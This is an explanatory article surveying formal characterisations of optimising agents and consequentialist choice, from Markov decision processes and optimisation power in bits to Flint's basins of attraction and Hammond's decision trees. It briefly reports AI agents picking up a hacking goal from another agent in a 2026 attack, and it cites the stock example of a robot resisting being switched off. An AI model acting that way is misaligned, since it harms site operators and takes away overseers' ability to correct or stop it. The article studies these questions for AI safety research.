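# Formal characterisations of optimising agents and consequentialist behaviour

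## What is meant by an optimiser, an agent and a consequentialist

A formal characterisation of an optimising agent is a mathematical statement of what it takes for a system to pursue an outcome. Economists, control engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have all written such statements. Researchers in AI safety have adopted them because many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that capable systems will model the world, rank possible outcomes and choose actions that lead to the highest-ranked one. The practical question is what would justify the claim that a capable AI system pursues some outcome, and what one could then expect it to do.

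*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a harmless goal can still be unsafe, because if its map marks a motorway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. Levine thinks AI agents can have goals, but accepts the old objection that only the operator has goals when the software is a calculator or compiler. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent.

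Researchers use several overlapping terms. An *optimiser*, in the broadest usage, is anything that reliably pushes its surroundings towards states that rank high on some scale, such as a thermostat or natural selection. An *agent* takes in observations and chooses actions. Many authors require more than this of an agent, but they disagree about what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent as a system that can take goal-directed actions of growing complexity and impact, in more than one domain and with little outside control. This definition still requires an account of "goal-directed". *Consequentialist* is the narrowest term and applies to a system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences.

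### A delivery robot as a decision problem

*Prototypical Applications*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a wheeled robot that carries parcels and drinks around a laboratory building. Its designers give it a map, goals and preferences. It observes its surroundings through cameras and sonar, and sends commands to its wheels and grippers. Some rooms need keys, and the robot could fall down a stairway. Suppose the robot is at the coffee machine with a cup to deliver to an office at the far end of the building. A short route runs past the stairs, and a long route avoids them.

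The usual mathematical description of such a situation is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, whether it holds the cup), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same description without the reward function, so that one can describe how the building works before attributing any goal to the robot.

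A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the robot chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. Standing still for ever is a policy. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes ranked higher, such as 10 for a quick delivery, 8 for a slow one and −20 for a fall. If the robot falls on one in ten trips by the short route past the stairs and never on the long route, the short route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and the long route has 8. An *expected utility maximiser* takes the long route because its expected utility is higher. The term covers both a robot that calculates expected utilities and one that behaves as if it did.

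Real robots seldom see everything that matters. A *partially observable* Markov decision process handles this by making the state hidden and adding a set of observations, each with a probability that depends on the state. The robot now needs a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, which it updates by Bayes's rule. Suppose that the floor by the stairs is wet one day in five, that the robot falls on half its trips across a wet floor and on none across a dry one, and that its camera registers glare on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Glare raises the probability of a wet floor from 0.2 to two thirds, and the expected utility of the short route drops to 0. Without glare, the probability falls to about 0.05, and the expected utility of the short route rises to about 9.2. The best policy is therefore to take the long route only when the camera registers glare, which yields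 8.92 on average.

*Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's performance from the best achievable performance. Always taking the long route has a regret of 0.92 here, and always taking the short one has a regret of 1.92. Richens and colleagues use a relative version suited to systems that accept many different goals. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal with up to some maximum number of successive sub-goals, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best policy would deliver the cup on 90% of mornings, a robot with δ = 0.2 must deliver it on at least 72%. This standard concerns only competence and does not require the robot's preferences to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

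The robot's *world model* consists of the probabilities for wet floors, falls and glare, if the robot has them or has information from which one could work them out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that the term is used for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the transition function with bounded error, which is the sense that matters for choosing actions. A robot that tracks its own position but has no information about what happens when it turns left lacks a world model in this sense.

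A world model can also be wrong. A robot whose model assumes that floors are wet one day in a hundred will take the short route even when its camera registers glare. It maximises expected utility under this model but still has a regret of 1.92. An observer who saw only its routes could not distinguish it from a robot with an accurate model and a utility of 5 for a fall. Because reckless goals and mistaken beliefs can produce the same behaviour, it is hard to infer either from behaviour alone.

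### Consequentialist reasoning

The informal definition common in AI safety comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. A system reasons as a consequentialist when it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. Suppose someone predicts that a robot carrying coffee will avoid the stairs because a fall would spill the coffee. This prediction assumes that the robot can forecast where each route leads, that the forecasts differ, that it prefers a delivered cup to a spilt one, and that it outputs the action with the better forecast. If any of these assumptions fails, the prediction is unsupported. A robot that follows a painted line around the stairs also arrives safely, but it is not reasoning as a consequentialist because it does not forecast outcomes.

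One way to reason is to work backwards from the goal. To get the coffee to the office, the robot must get through the door, which requires the key, so it must first visit whoever holds the key. A chess program that searches ahead does something comparable within a single domain. Arbital describes the ability to cross domains as a critical part of human intelligence, and gives the example of a chess move that wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins the money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

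Consequentialism means different things in AI safety and moral philosophy. In moral philosophy, it is the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. In AI safety, it means choosing actions for their expected outcomes, however those outcomes are ranked. A robot that steals a key to deliver coffee is reasoning as a consequentialist in this sense, even if every moral theory condemns the theft. A convinced utilitarian who brushes their teeth out of habit is not reasoning this way at that moment.

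Some processes get the results of consequentialist reasoning without doing any. Natural selection has no model of the world, yet it is roughly true that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey. A learning system that plays the video game Pong may simply repeat moves that won before. Arbital calls these cases pseudoconsequentialist. They differ from real consequentialists when the environment changes. For example, natural selection did not immediately adjust when humans started using birth control. Arbital nevertheless predicts many of the same safety problems from both, since a strategy that reliably brings about an outcome can be dangerous even if nothing forecast that outcome. It also raises the concern that hard enough optimisation of almost anything will eventually produce explicit consequentialists, as natural selection produced humans. The stronger claim that all sufficiently powerful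 systems must share a common decision core goes beyond the definition and needs its own evidence.

### Behaviour and structure

The word "because" in Arbital's definition refers to what goes on inside the system. Other definitions do not refer to this. A *behavioural* characterisation depends only on the system's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation. A *structural* characterisation depends on how the system computes what to do.

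A chess program that searches works through the opponent's possible replies to each legal move, its own answers to those and so on, scores the positions at the end and plays the move with the best result. If its move in every position were stored in a table, a second program that only looked up moves in the table would play exactly the same games. A behavioural definition must classify the two programs alike. Under a structural definition, only the first has a *decision core*, meaning internal machinery that predicts the results of possible actions, evaluates those results and selects an action accordingly.

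*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) uses the example of noughts and crosses, because a complete table of moves is easy to build for that game but would be far too big for chess. Shah then reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program uses the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to "any opponent with half a brain". One commenter replied that the table also depended on a goal, held by whoever or whatever filled it in. Shah agreed, and added that such a goal need not be internal to the AI system.

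There is still a good case for the behavioural side. If two systems would do the same thing in every possible situation, they are equally safe, and a definition meant to track safety need not distinguish them. But the two noughts-and-crosses programs did not meet that condition, because they matched on every position only under the ordinary rules, and the rules are part of the situation. A finite table cannot hold entries for every variant of the rules. In practice, a difference in structure tends to show up as a difference in behaviour somewhere, often outside the range that anyone has tested. So even someone who cares only about what a system does has a reason to look inside it.

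The same kind of test works on hardware. Levine suggests wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then responds to each drop in temperature with more cooling, so the room gets even colder. It can hold its target temperature only as long as the equipment around it stays the same.

Evaluators sometimes mix structural and behavioural characterisations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades an AI system's purpose. The lowest grade is for systems with "no goal representation", which is a structural description. But the evidence for the grade is behavioural: whether the goal stays stable under ambiguity, whether the system resists attempts to redirect it, and whether its actions stay consistent from turn to turn. In ordinary games of chess, the searching program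 and the table would produce identical evidence on all three.

### Three demands on a definition

A usable definition must exclude some behaviour. If the delivery robot spins in the corridor until its battery dies, it has performed perfectly according to a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other. Any behaviour would count as pursuing a goal if this did. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but admits to having no theory of where to draw the line. Excluding strange goals is also not enough. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Since no path leads to cheese, all paths are equally good, and aimless wandering is indistinguishable from optimal cheese-seeking. A definition based on optimal choice must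 therefore also require that the system's choices affect whether it reaches the goal.

People must also be able to check a definition on a real system, using a limited number of tests on a network whose weights nobody designed by hand. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness, as an objective property, can be checked in this way. One difficulty is deciding how finely to specify the goal. A robot that always delivers hot coffee may have the goal of delivering coffee, or of delivering it before it cools. Another difficulty arises when there is more than one agent. If a second mouse is added to the maze, each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

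Structural methods did no better in their one experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which identified each network's task no more accurately than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the networks were simple classifiers that never acted on anything, and a probe that reads a large network's activations as it runs has more information than a probe of raw weights.

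Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits the system. Even so, two investigators can reach the same answer, and a further test can prove them both wrong, but only if they first agree on the candidate goals and the test environments. Another option is to measure a related property without referring to goals, such as an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, at which the system still succeeds about half the time. Levine gives a figure of about sixteen hours on a suite of software tasks as of May 2026, with a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Anyone with the tasks can check the figure, but it does not identify what goals a system pursues.

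The last demand is that a definition support predictions about new situations, and this one matters most for safety. People attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do in circumstances where nobody has observed it. In a stock example from AI safety, the delivery robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so a robot that really pursues delivery might resist being switched off. Whether goals lead to power-seeking of this kind in general is a separate question, but a description of the robot would be of little use to its owner if it didn't help predict how the robot would respond to an attempt to switch it off.

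Explaining a system's behaviour by a goal also has to yield better predictions than other explanations do. Shah suspects that people often use "it is pursuing a goal" as the default explanation for anything impressive they do not yet understand, and replace it with a better one once they do. For example, someone told only that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was trying to win could predict that it would play well. Knowing that it learned by playing against itself, they could predict more specifically that it would probably cope badly with tactics that never came up in those games, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible.

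## Recognising optimisation in a physical process

Two definitions of optimisation apply to any physical process, from a ball rolling downhill to a team building a house. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, bases his on how improbable the result is, while Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, bases his on whether the process would still reach its result if something disturbed it. Neither requires an observer to know how the system works inside.

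### Optimisation power in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the size of the target that a process hits. One ranks all the possible outcomes and finds the share of them that rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred. The optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share:

bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached)

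The best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 10 bits, and the second best scores 9. Each additional bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good. Someone randomly shuffling a book's letters would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a Shakespeare play, but even that result has a manageable score because the scale is logarithmic.

If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share of outcomes ranked at least as high becomes their total probability. *Draft introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) ranks the results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads has a probability of one in eight and scores 3 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, because half of all results have at least two heads. The score depends on the order of the outcomes but not on how much better one is than another. Since a middling result reached by chance already scores about 1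 bit, Altair prefers to measure change by subtracting the starting state's score from the final state's. Turning over the last coin to get from two heads to three therefore scores 2 bits.

The score therefore depends on a ranking and on a baseline distribution, which is the probability of each outcome without optimisation. Suppose a stray coffee cup could be in any of 1,024 places in a building, all equally likely, and the delivery robot brings it to the right desk. The robot scores 10 bits. If the cleaners would have taken the cup to that desk half the time anyway, the same delivery scores 1 bit. Altair describes a rocket that brings samples home from another planet. One could spread the baseline evenly over all the space between the planets, over all outcomes that release as much energy as the fuel, or only over orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The samples' return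 becomes less surprising as the observer assumes more. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the choice explicit by requiring the distribution of outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.

The observer can also choose any ranking of outcomes. Thirty coin tosses produce a random-looking string, which would score 30 bits under a ranking that put exactly that string first. Yudkowsky therefore proposes treating something as an optimiser only if stating its goal and how capable it is shortens the total description of what happens. For a random string it does not, because stating the goal takes as long as listing the tosses. There must also be no better description that leaves out goals. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Goals are useful when an observer can predict where a process will end up but not the steps it will take.

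One commenter on the essay pointed out that the formula ignores search effort, so a process that tries 1,024 options and keeps the best scores the same as one that finds the best option at its first attempt. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a separate quantity and depends on who is searching, since a problem that is hard for one mind can be trivial for another. Another commenter noted that a positive score can be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests luck, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The score therefore has to be compared both with chance and with what an optimiser would have achieved.

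### Basins, targets and disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, its *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. Flint imagines a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone comes in at night and removes a few walls, the builders put them back the next day and still finish the house in the blueprint. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because although they eventually come to rest, moving one of them on the way changes where they end up. A satellite in orbit is not one either, because if it is pushed out of its orbit, it stays in the new one.

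The system in this definition is the whole chamber, including the builders and the house. Flint does not assume that one can always divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. *Duality* is the degree to which one can do so, and it is one of three properties Flint uses to compare systems. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how severe they can be, while it keeps moving towards its targets. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to another street but not from changes to critical parts of its computer's memory. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different set of targets while leaving it an optimising system. For example, altering a few memory cells could make a robot carry a vase to a different room. Theorems about which systems tend to seek power start from a mathematical version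 of this property.

### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's leading example is a short program that looks for the number x at which (x² − 2)² is smallest. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). On each pass, the program multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from its current estimate, which amounts to replacing x with

x × (1.008 − 0.004x²)

The program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸. Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and then climbs to 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, the next pass brings it down to 4.54, and it still reaches √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

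Flint takes every number that the computer can represent as part of the basin, and √2 as the only target. The formula shows that the basin is smaller than this:

- A start at −1 leads to −√2, because the formula treats positive and negative numbers alike.
- A start at 0 stays there. The slope is zero, so the program stops at once and outputs 0.
- Starts beyond about 22.4 in size diverge. Each step overshoots zero and lands further out on the other side. From 23, the estimate goes to −25.5, 40.5 and −225, and within ten passes the numbers are too large for the computer to handle.

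For starting values between about 15.9 and 22.4, the estimate also overshoots but recovers, and small differences in the starting value affect where it ends up. Starting at 20 leads to −√2, and starting at 22 leads to √2.

The program is still an optimising system if we count both roots as targets and limit the basin to about 22.4 on either side of zero. It is robust to changes in the estimate but much less robust to changes in its other variables. With a step size of 0.2, for example, the estimate jumps about and does not settle on either root. The program is also easy to retarget, since changing the 2 subtracted from x² to a 3 makes it find √3.

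### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, so the ball and valley form an optimising system. The system is robust to changes in the ball's position and speed, but not to a barrier across the slope or to the ball becoming a cube. Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands disturbances that the ball and valley alone would not. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree, with the ball near the low end of a scale of robustness and the robot further up.

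But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. A single flipped bit in its memory could disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on which disturbances one counts and how much weight each gets. Flint points out that flipping a sign in the robot's code may make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley as reliably as it once did to the lowest. Flint suggests that a system one can redirect in this way, without making it less robust, may have something in common with an agent.

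Optimisation power depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose the valley has 1,024 places where a ball could rest. A ball at the lowest one scores 10 bits if the baseline makes all the places equally likely, and 0 bits if the baseline includes gravity, since the ball would certainly have got there. Adding the robot changes neither score while the slope is clear. If a barrier stops the ball on 15 out of 16 releases, a robot that always gets it to the bottom scores 4 bits against a baseline of gravity and the barrier. The score depends only on the obstacles that were present, whereas robustness also covers obstacles that never came up. Robustness is therefore more useful for predicting what a system will do in new situations, but measuring it requires many experiments or a good model of the system.

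### Bottle caps, trees and thermostats

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) tests a common type of definition, under which a system optimises for something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap counts as an optimiser under such definitions because it keeps water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. If an open bottle would keep its water through only one in 1,024 knocks, the cap scores 10 bits for one knock, as many as a search that finds the best of 1,024 options.

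Yudkowsky's full account excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions goals. Filan is uneasy about excluding it on these grounds, since the same reasoning would exclude a system that optimises badly, in complicated ways, if someone could predict its behaviour from its source code. Filan therefore adds a case that has no such simple description. A person without a working liver could not earn money and would have a much lower bank balance, yet few people would say that the liver is optimising the bank balance.

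Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap more directly. The basin and the target set both consist of the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move from a larger set to a smaller one. If a molecule gets out, it has no tendency to go back in. One commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. It would stay on in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, even when people tried to remove it. As for the liver, Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

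Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real optimisers. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024) describes a competent Go player who does not know that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if the player plays badly or vanishes. Removing the player would improve their side's chances, but it does not follow that the player is trying to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. A commenter replied that if the player's goal was for their side to win by any means, failing to hand over to the champion was a shortcoming, and that the player may instead have been optimising to win unaided.

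A tree qualifies as an optimising system. Flint considers one in a closed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. Whether it starts as a seed, a sapling or a stump, the tree grows towards its maximum size. Cutting off a branch changes its final shape but not this tendency. Its duality is low because the part that optimises can't be separated from the part being optimised. Changing its target, for example to leaves of another shape, would require the same genetic edit in all of its cells. Its score in bits can take almost any value, depending on the baseline. A full-grown tree is extremely improbable compared with a random arrangement of the same atoms, but unremarkable compared with what usually grows from a healthy seed in good soil.

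A thermostat, with its heater and the room, also meets Flint's definition. The room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window, as long as the heater is strong enough, and turning the dial gives the system a new target. If an unheated room would be equally likely to be in any of 32 one-degree bands, keeping it in the right band scores 5 bits. For a full day of hourly readings, the score would be 120 bits if the hours were independent, and somewhat less in a real room, where one hour's temperature helps to predict the next. But Yudkowsky's test gives no reason to describe the thermostat in terms of goals, because "the heater comes on below 20 degrees" predicts every step and is about as short as "it is trying to reach 20 degrees".

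### How small is small, and who chooses the states?

Flint's definition does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. If it need only be smaller by a single configuration, almost anything that changes irreversibly is an optimising system. Flint considers the universe, which is heading towards maximum disorder. Nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set fills almost the whole basin. Flint first concludes that the universe does not qualify, and then that it might be more accurate to call it an extremely weak optimising system. The second answer is better because it replaces an arbitrary threshold with the ratio of the target set's size to the basin's. The negative logarithm of this ratio is a number of bits, so one can combine Flint's definition with Yudkowsky's scale.

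Computing a ratio requires a way of measuring sets of states, and different ways can give very different results. Measured by length on the number line between −100 and 100, the square-root program reaches a root from about 22% of starting points. But the computer can represent only certain numbers, and they are packed most densely near zero. The program stops immediately from any start within about a billionth of zero, because the slope there is so small. If each number that a standard 64-bit format can represent is counted once, the program reaches a root from only about one start in sixty. Both figures are correct for their own way of measuring. Flint recommends always describing the physical configuration of the whole computer, not just the variable x, so that an analyst doesn't leave out the machinery that performs the optimisation, but this does not determine how to count the configurations.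 Investigators can still compare two systems fairly if they choose the states and the way of counting them before they run the tests.

Another objection is that the definition is not new. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) defines an attractor, roughly, as a closed set of states towards which a system evolves from "many" starting states. Flint acknowledges the similarity. A reviewer of Flint's essay added that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance still heads for the same targets. This is correct if the state includes everything that a disturbance could affect, such as the program's code and step size. Flint's account is then mainly useful as advice to measure how far an attractor's basin extends in each direction and how small a change would redirect the system.

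The same reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which is what makes an agent dangerous. An agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If every attractor counts, "optimisation risk" covers pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although these problems need very different solutions. The reviewer would also rather rank states continuously than divide them into targets and non-targets. Flint's example of a person earning money has no final target, because the bank balance can always go higher.

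*Defining optimization*, a wiki page from Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, accepts that attractors are optimisers and reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting class. This is consistent, but it means that passing Flint's test is little evidence that a system is dangerous. Danger depends much more on the variety of disturbances the system can overcome, and the reviewer's worlds that an agent has never seen are an extreme case.

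### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that "optimiser" covers two different things. A *selection* process can try out options, get feedback on each and keep the best. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, works this way. Only its final output matters, and testing a bad option does not make the others worse. A *control* process has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and every turn affects which turns remain possible. *Selection vs Control* illustrates the difference with an imagined device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back. They could find a target by visiting different places, while the missile has to steer towards it.

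The distinction between selection and control affects how bits of optimisation are counted. In selection, the options are explicit, so one can compare the winner with an option picked at random. When a missile is controlled, the alternatives are paths it never took, so an observer has to decide what it might have done instead and what an unguided missile would do. The observer may also have to infer the goal, because a controller need not represent it. Much of the trouble with baselines comes from applying a measure suited to selection to controllers.

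Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which reserved the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans, using an objective represented inside them. This definition excludes bottle caps, but also plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings, and probably guided missiles, which may track a target with a simple world model and then apply a fixed formula. A chess program is a controller, since each move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by searching. Demski describes putting a search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one, but thinks systems become agent-like at some point before that stage.

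When a controller uses a search to choose its actions, each part needs its own standard. One judges the search by how good its choices are according to the system's model of the world, and the controller by what happens in the world. A search can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a neural network in a physics simulation to control a robot. The training selects among networks, and the finished network controls the robot whether or not it does any searching itself.

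Demski tries several ways to define the boundary between selection and control precisely and finds exceptions to each. One attempt equates selection with cases where earlier choices do not affect later options. A gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time, but Demski still considers this control because every bet costs real money. Another attempt equates selection with processes in which only the end result matters. Natural selection is an exception because organisms must survive during the process. Demski eventually suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and both analyses are useful for a chess program.

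### Later attempts at a formal definition

*Optimization* and related wiki pages, from Altair's work with Dovetail, separate ideas that the earlier definitions did not distinguish. They start with an ordering of states. An optimising system moves to higher states in this ordering over time, and it need not contain an optimiser. If one can attribute the rise to a particular region of the system, that region is the optimiser. As *Order-theoretic optimization* explains, an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is rising, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires more structure, such as a probability distribution. A probability distribution lets Dovetail measure optimisation in bits. Dovetail uses "optimisation power" to mean bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it to mean the number of bits.

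This approach allows trivial targets, like the utility function that rewards a robot for spinning in the corridor, because an observer can rank states in whatever order the system visited them. In a comment on the 2023 draft, Altair calls this a solved problem. The follow-up, *Draft inferring minimizers*, uses the length of the shortest program that describes an ordering, a measure closely related to Yudkowsky's message-length test. It covers only what Altair calls the "easy" case. Dovetail's wiki still lists a definition of optimisation among its core research problems, with no accepted answer. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, from 2025, lists four explanatory posts and two with small original results, but no papers. In a 2018 post, Filan asked for a definition that one could check by reading a system's code, and in a later review of the post, Filan reported knowing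 of none.

Flint describes an optimising system as physically closed, but the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never turn into the same one. Daniel C concludes in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that many starting states can converge on a few targets only in part of a system, while something else absorbs the difference. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, for example, the ground and air take up its energy as heat. Flint's definition therefore applies to the ball's position but not to the exact state of every atom in the valley.

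Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an agent to put part of its surroundings in order. It can release waste heat. It can store a record of the earlier disorder in its own memory, as the imaginary Maxwell's demon does when it sorts gas molecules. Or it can use information it already has. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent's memory correctly records which. If the agent flips the switch only when the record reads "on", the switch always ends up off. The record is unchanged, and the total disorder is the same as before, because the switch and the record had only one bit of uncertainty between them, and the record still has it.

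This work also partly addresses the problem of baselines. *Algorithmic entropy* measures the disorder of a single state by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, so it does not depend on anyone's beliefs about which states are likely. It does depend on the programming language and on how finely the state is described, though Daniel C cites an argument that the choice of language makes little difference for realistic computers. The ranking of states must still be specified separately. A room with all its gas on the left has about the same algorithmic entropy as one with all its gas on the right, so we cannot tell from the entropy which of the two the demon was aiming for.

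## Defining consequentialist choice

Flint's and Yudkowsky's definitions apply to a ball in a valley as well as to a robot, because neither involves choice. Consequentialist choice is a narrower concept, in which the options affect what is chosen only through the outcomes they lead to. Testing a system for this requires knowing how it would respond to a range of choices, including many it has never faced.

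### An optimiser as a function

Higher-order game theory, which drops the assumption that players maximise, models an optimiser as a function. The function takes a *task* u, which assigns a payoff u(x) to each option x, and returns ψ(u), the set of options that the system might choose. The model is wrong if the system ever chooses an option outside this set.

An optimiser is *consequentialist* if it accepts or rejects options with equal payoffs together. For every task u and all options x and y:

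if u(x) = u(y), then x is in ψ(u) exactly when y is in ψ(u)

It is also *context-independent* if the payoffs it accepts depend only on which payoffs are available, regardless of which options yield them or how many do. Suppose options A, B and C have payoffs of 5, 5 and 3.

| Rule | Options accepted | Consequentialist? | Context-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | A, B | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfice: accept any payoff of at least 4 | A, B | Yes | Yes |
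| Satisfice: accept anything at least as good as C | A, B, C | Yes | No |
| Accept anything better than average | A, B | Yes | No |
| Take the first on the list | A | No | No |

The two kinds of satisficing differ because C's payoff can change. If A and C swap payoffs, the available payoffs are still 5 and 3, but the rule that compares everything with C now rejects the 3. The better-than-average rule fails for a similar reason. It accepts a payoff of 4 when the payoffs are 0, 0, 4 and 10, which average 3.5, but rejects it when they are 0, 4, 10 and 10, which average 6.

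A system that always chose A in the original task would be compatible with all five rules, because choosing A does not reveal whether it would also have accepted B. To distinguish between the rules, an observer has to change the task. If the payoffs become 3, 5 and 5, for example, only the last rule requires the system to take the 3. A system can meet both conditions without choosing sensibly, since one that always minimises its payoff also meets them. The system also does not need a decision core, since a lookup table could respond to each task in the same way as a maximiser.

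Payoffs can be physical outcomes rather than numbers, such as where the delivery robot's cup ends up. The task then describes the building, and the robot's preferences belong to ψ. An engineer can learn the task by studying the building, and learn about ψ by putting the robot in different buildings. This would be impossible if the payoffs were the robot's own utilities, because nobody could vary the task without already knowing what the robot preferred. Whether the robot has a utility function is then an empirical question. It has one if some assignment of numbers to outcomes makes ψ(u), in every task, the set of options whose outcomes have the highest number.

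### From decision trees to a preference ordering

The economist Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, derives a preference ordering from behaviour instead of assuming one. The argument uses *decision trees*, which branch wherever the system makes a choice or chance intervenes, and end in consequences. A behaviour rule specifies at least one acceptable move at every choice point. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, a plain-language summary of Hammond's 1988 paper of the same name, gives three premises:

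- **Consequentialism.** If the same consequences are achievable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
- **Consistency.** What is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the consequences.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) illustrates the appeal of consistency with a story from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. If he buys both together, he makes a purchase he could have predicted he would regret.

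Suppose the delivery robot can now bring coffee, tea or water. One drink counts as "at least as good" as another if the rule accepts the first when only those two are achievable. Any two drinks are comparable because the rule always accepts at least one. The rest of the derivation has four steps.

1. Suppose that coffee is acceptable when all three drinks are achievable. Build a tree in which the robot either takes the water or moves on to a second point, where it chooses between coffee and tea. By consequentialism, coffee is still acceptable, so the robot may move on and then take the coffee. By consistency, coffee is acceptable when only coffee and tea are achievable. An acceptable drink is therefore at least as good as every other drink on the menu.
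2. Suppose that tea is also at least as good as coffee. Tea is then acceptable at the second point, which the robot can reach by an acceptable move. So tea is acceptable from the full menu as well.
3. Suppose that coffee is at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as water. Something on the full menu must be acceptable. If water is, then tea is too, by step 2. If tea is, then so is coffee. Coffee is therefore acceptable in every case, and by step 1 it is at least as good as water. The ranking is transitive.
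4. Replace the robot's first choice with chance. With probability p it gets to choose between coffee and tea, and otherwise it brings water. By consistency, it chooses between coffee and tea as it would if there were no water. By consequentialism, it must make the matching choice if someone simply offers it two lotteries, "coffee with probability p, otherwise water" and "tea with probability p, otherwise water".

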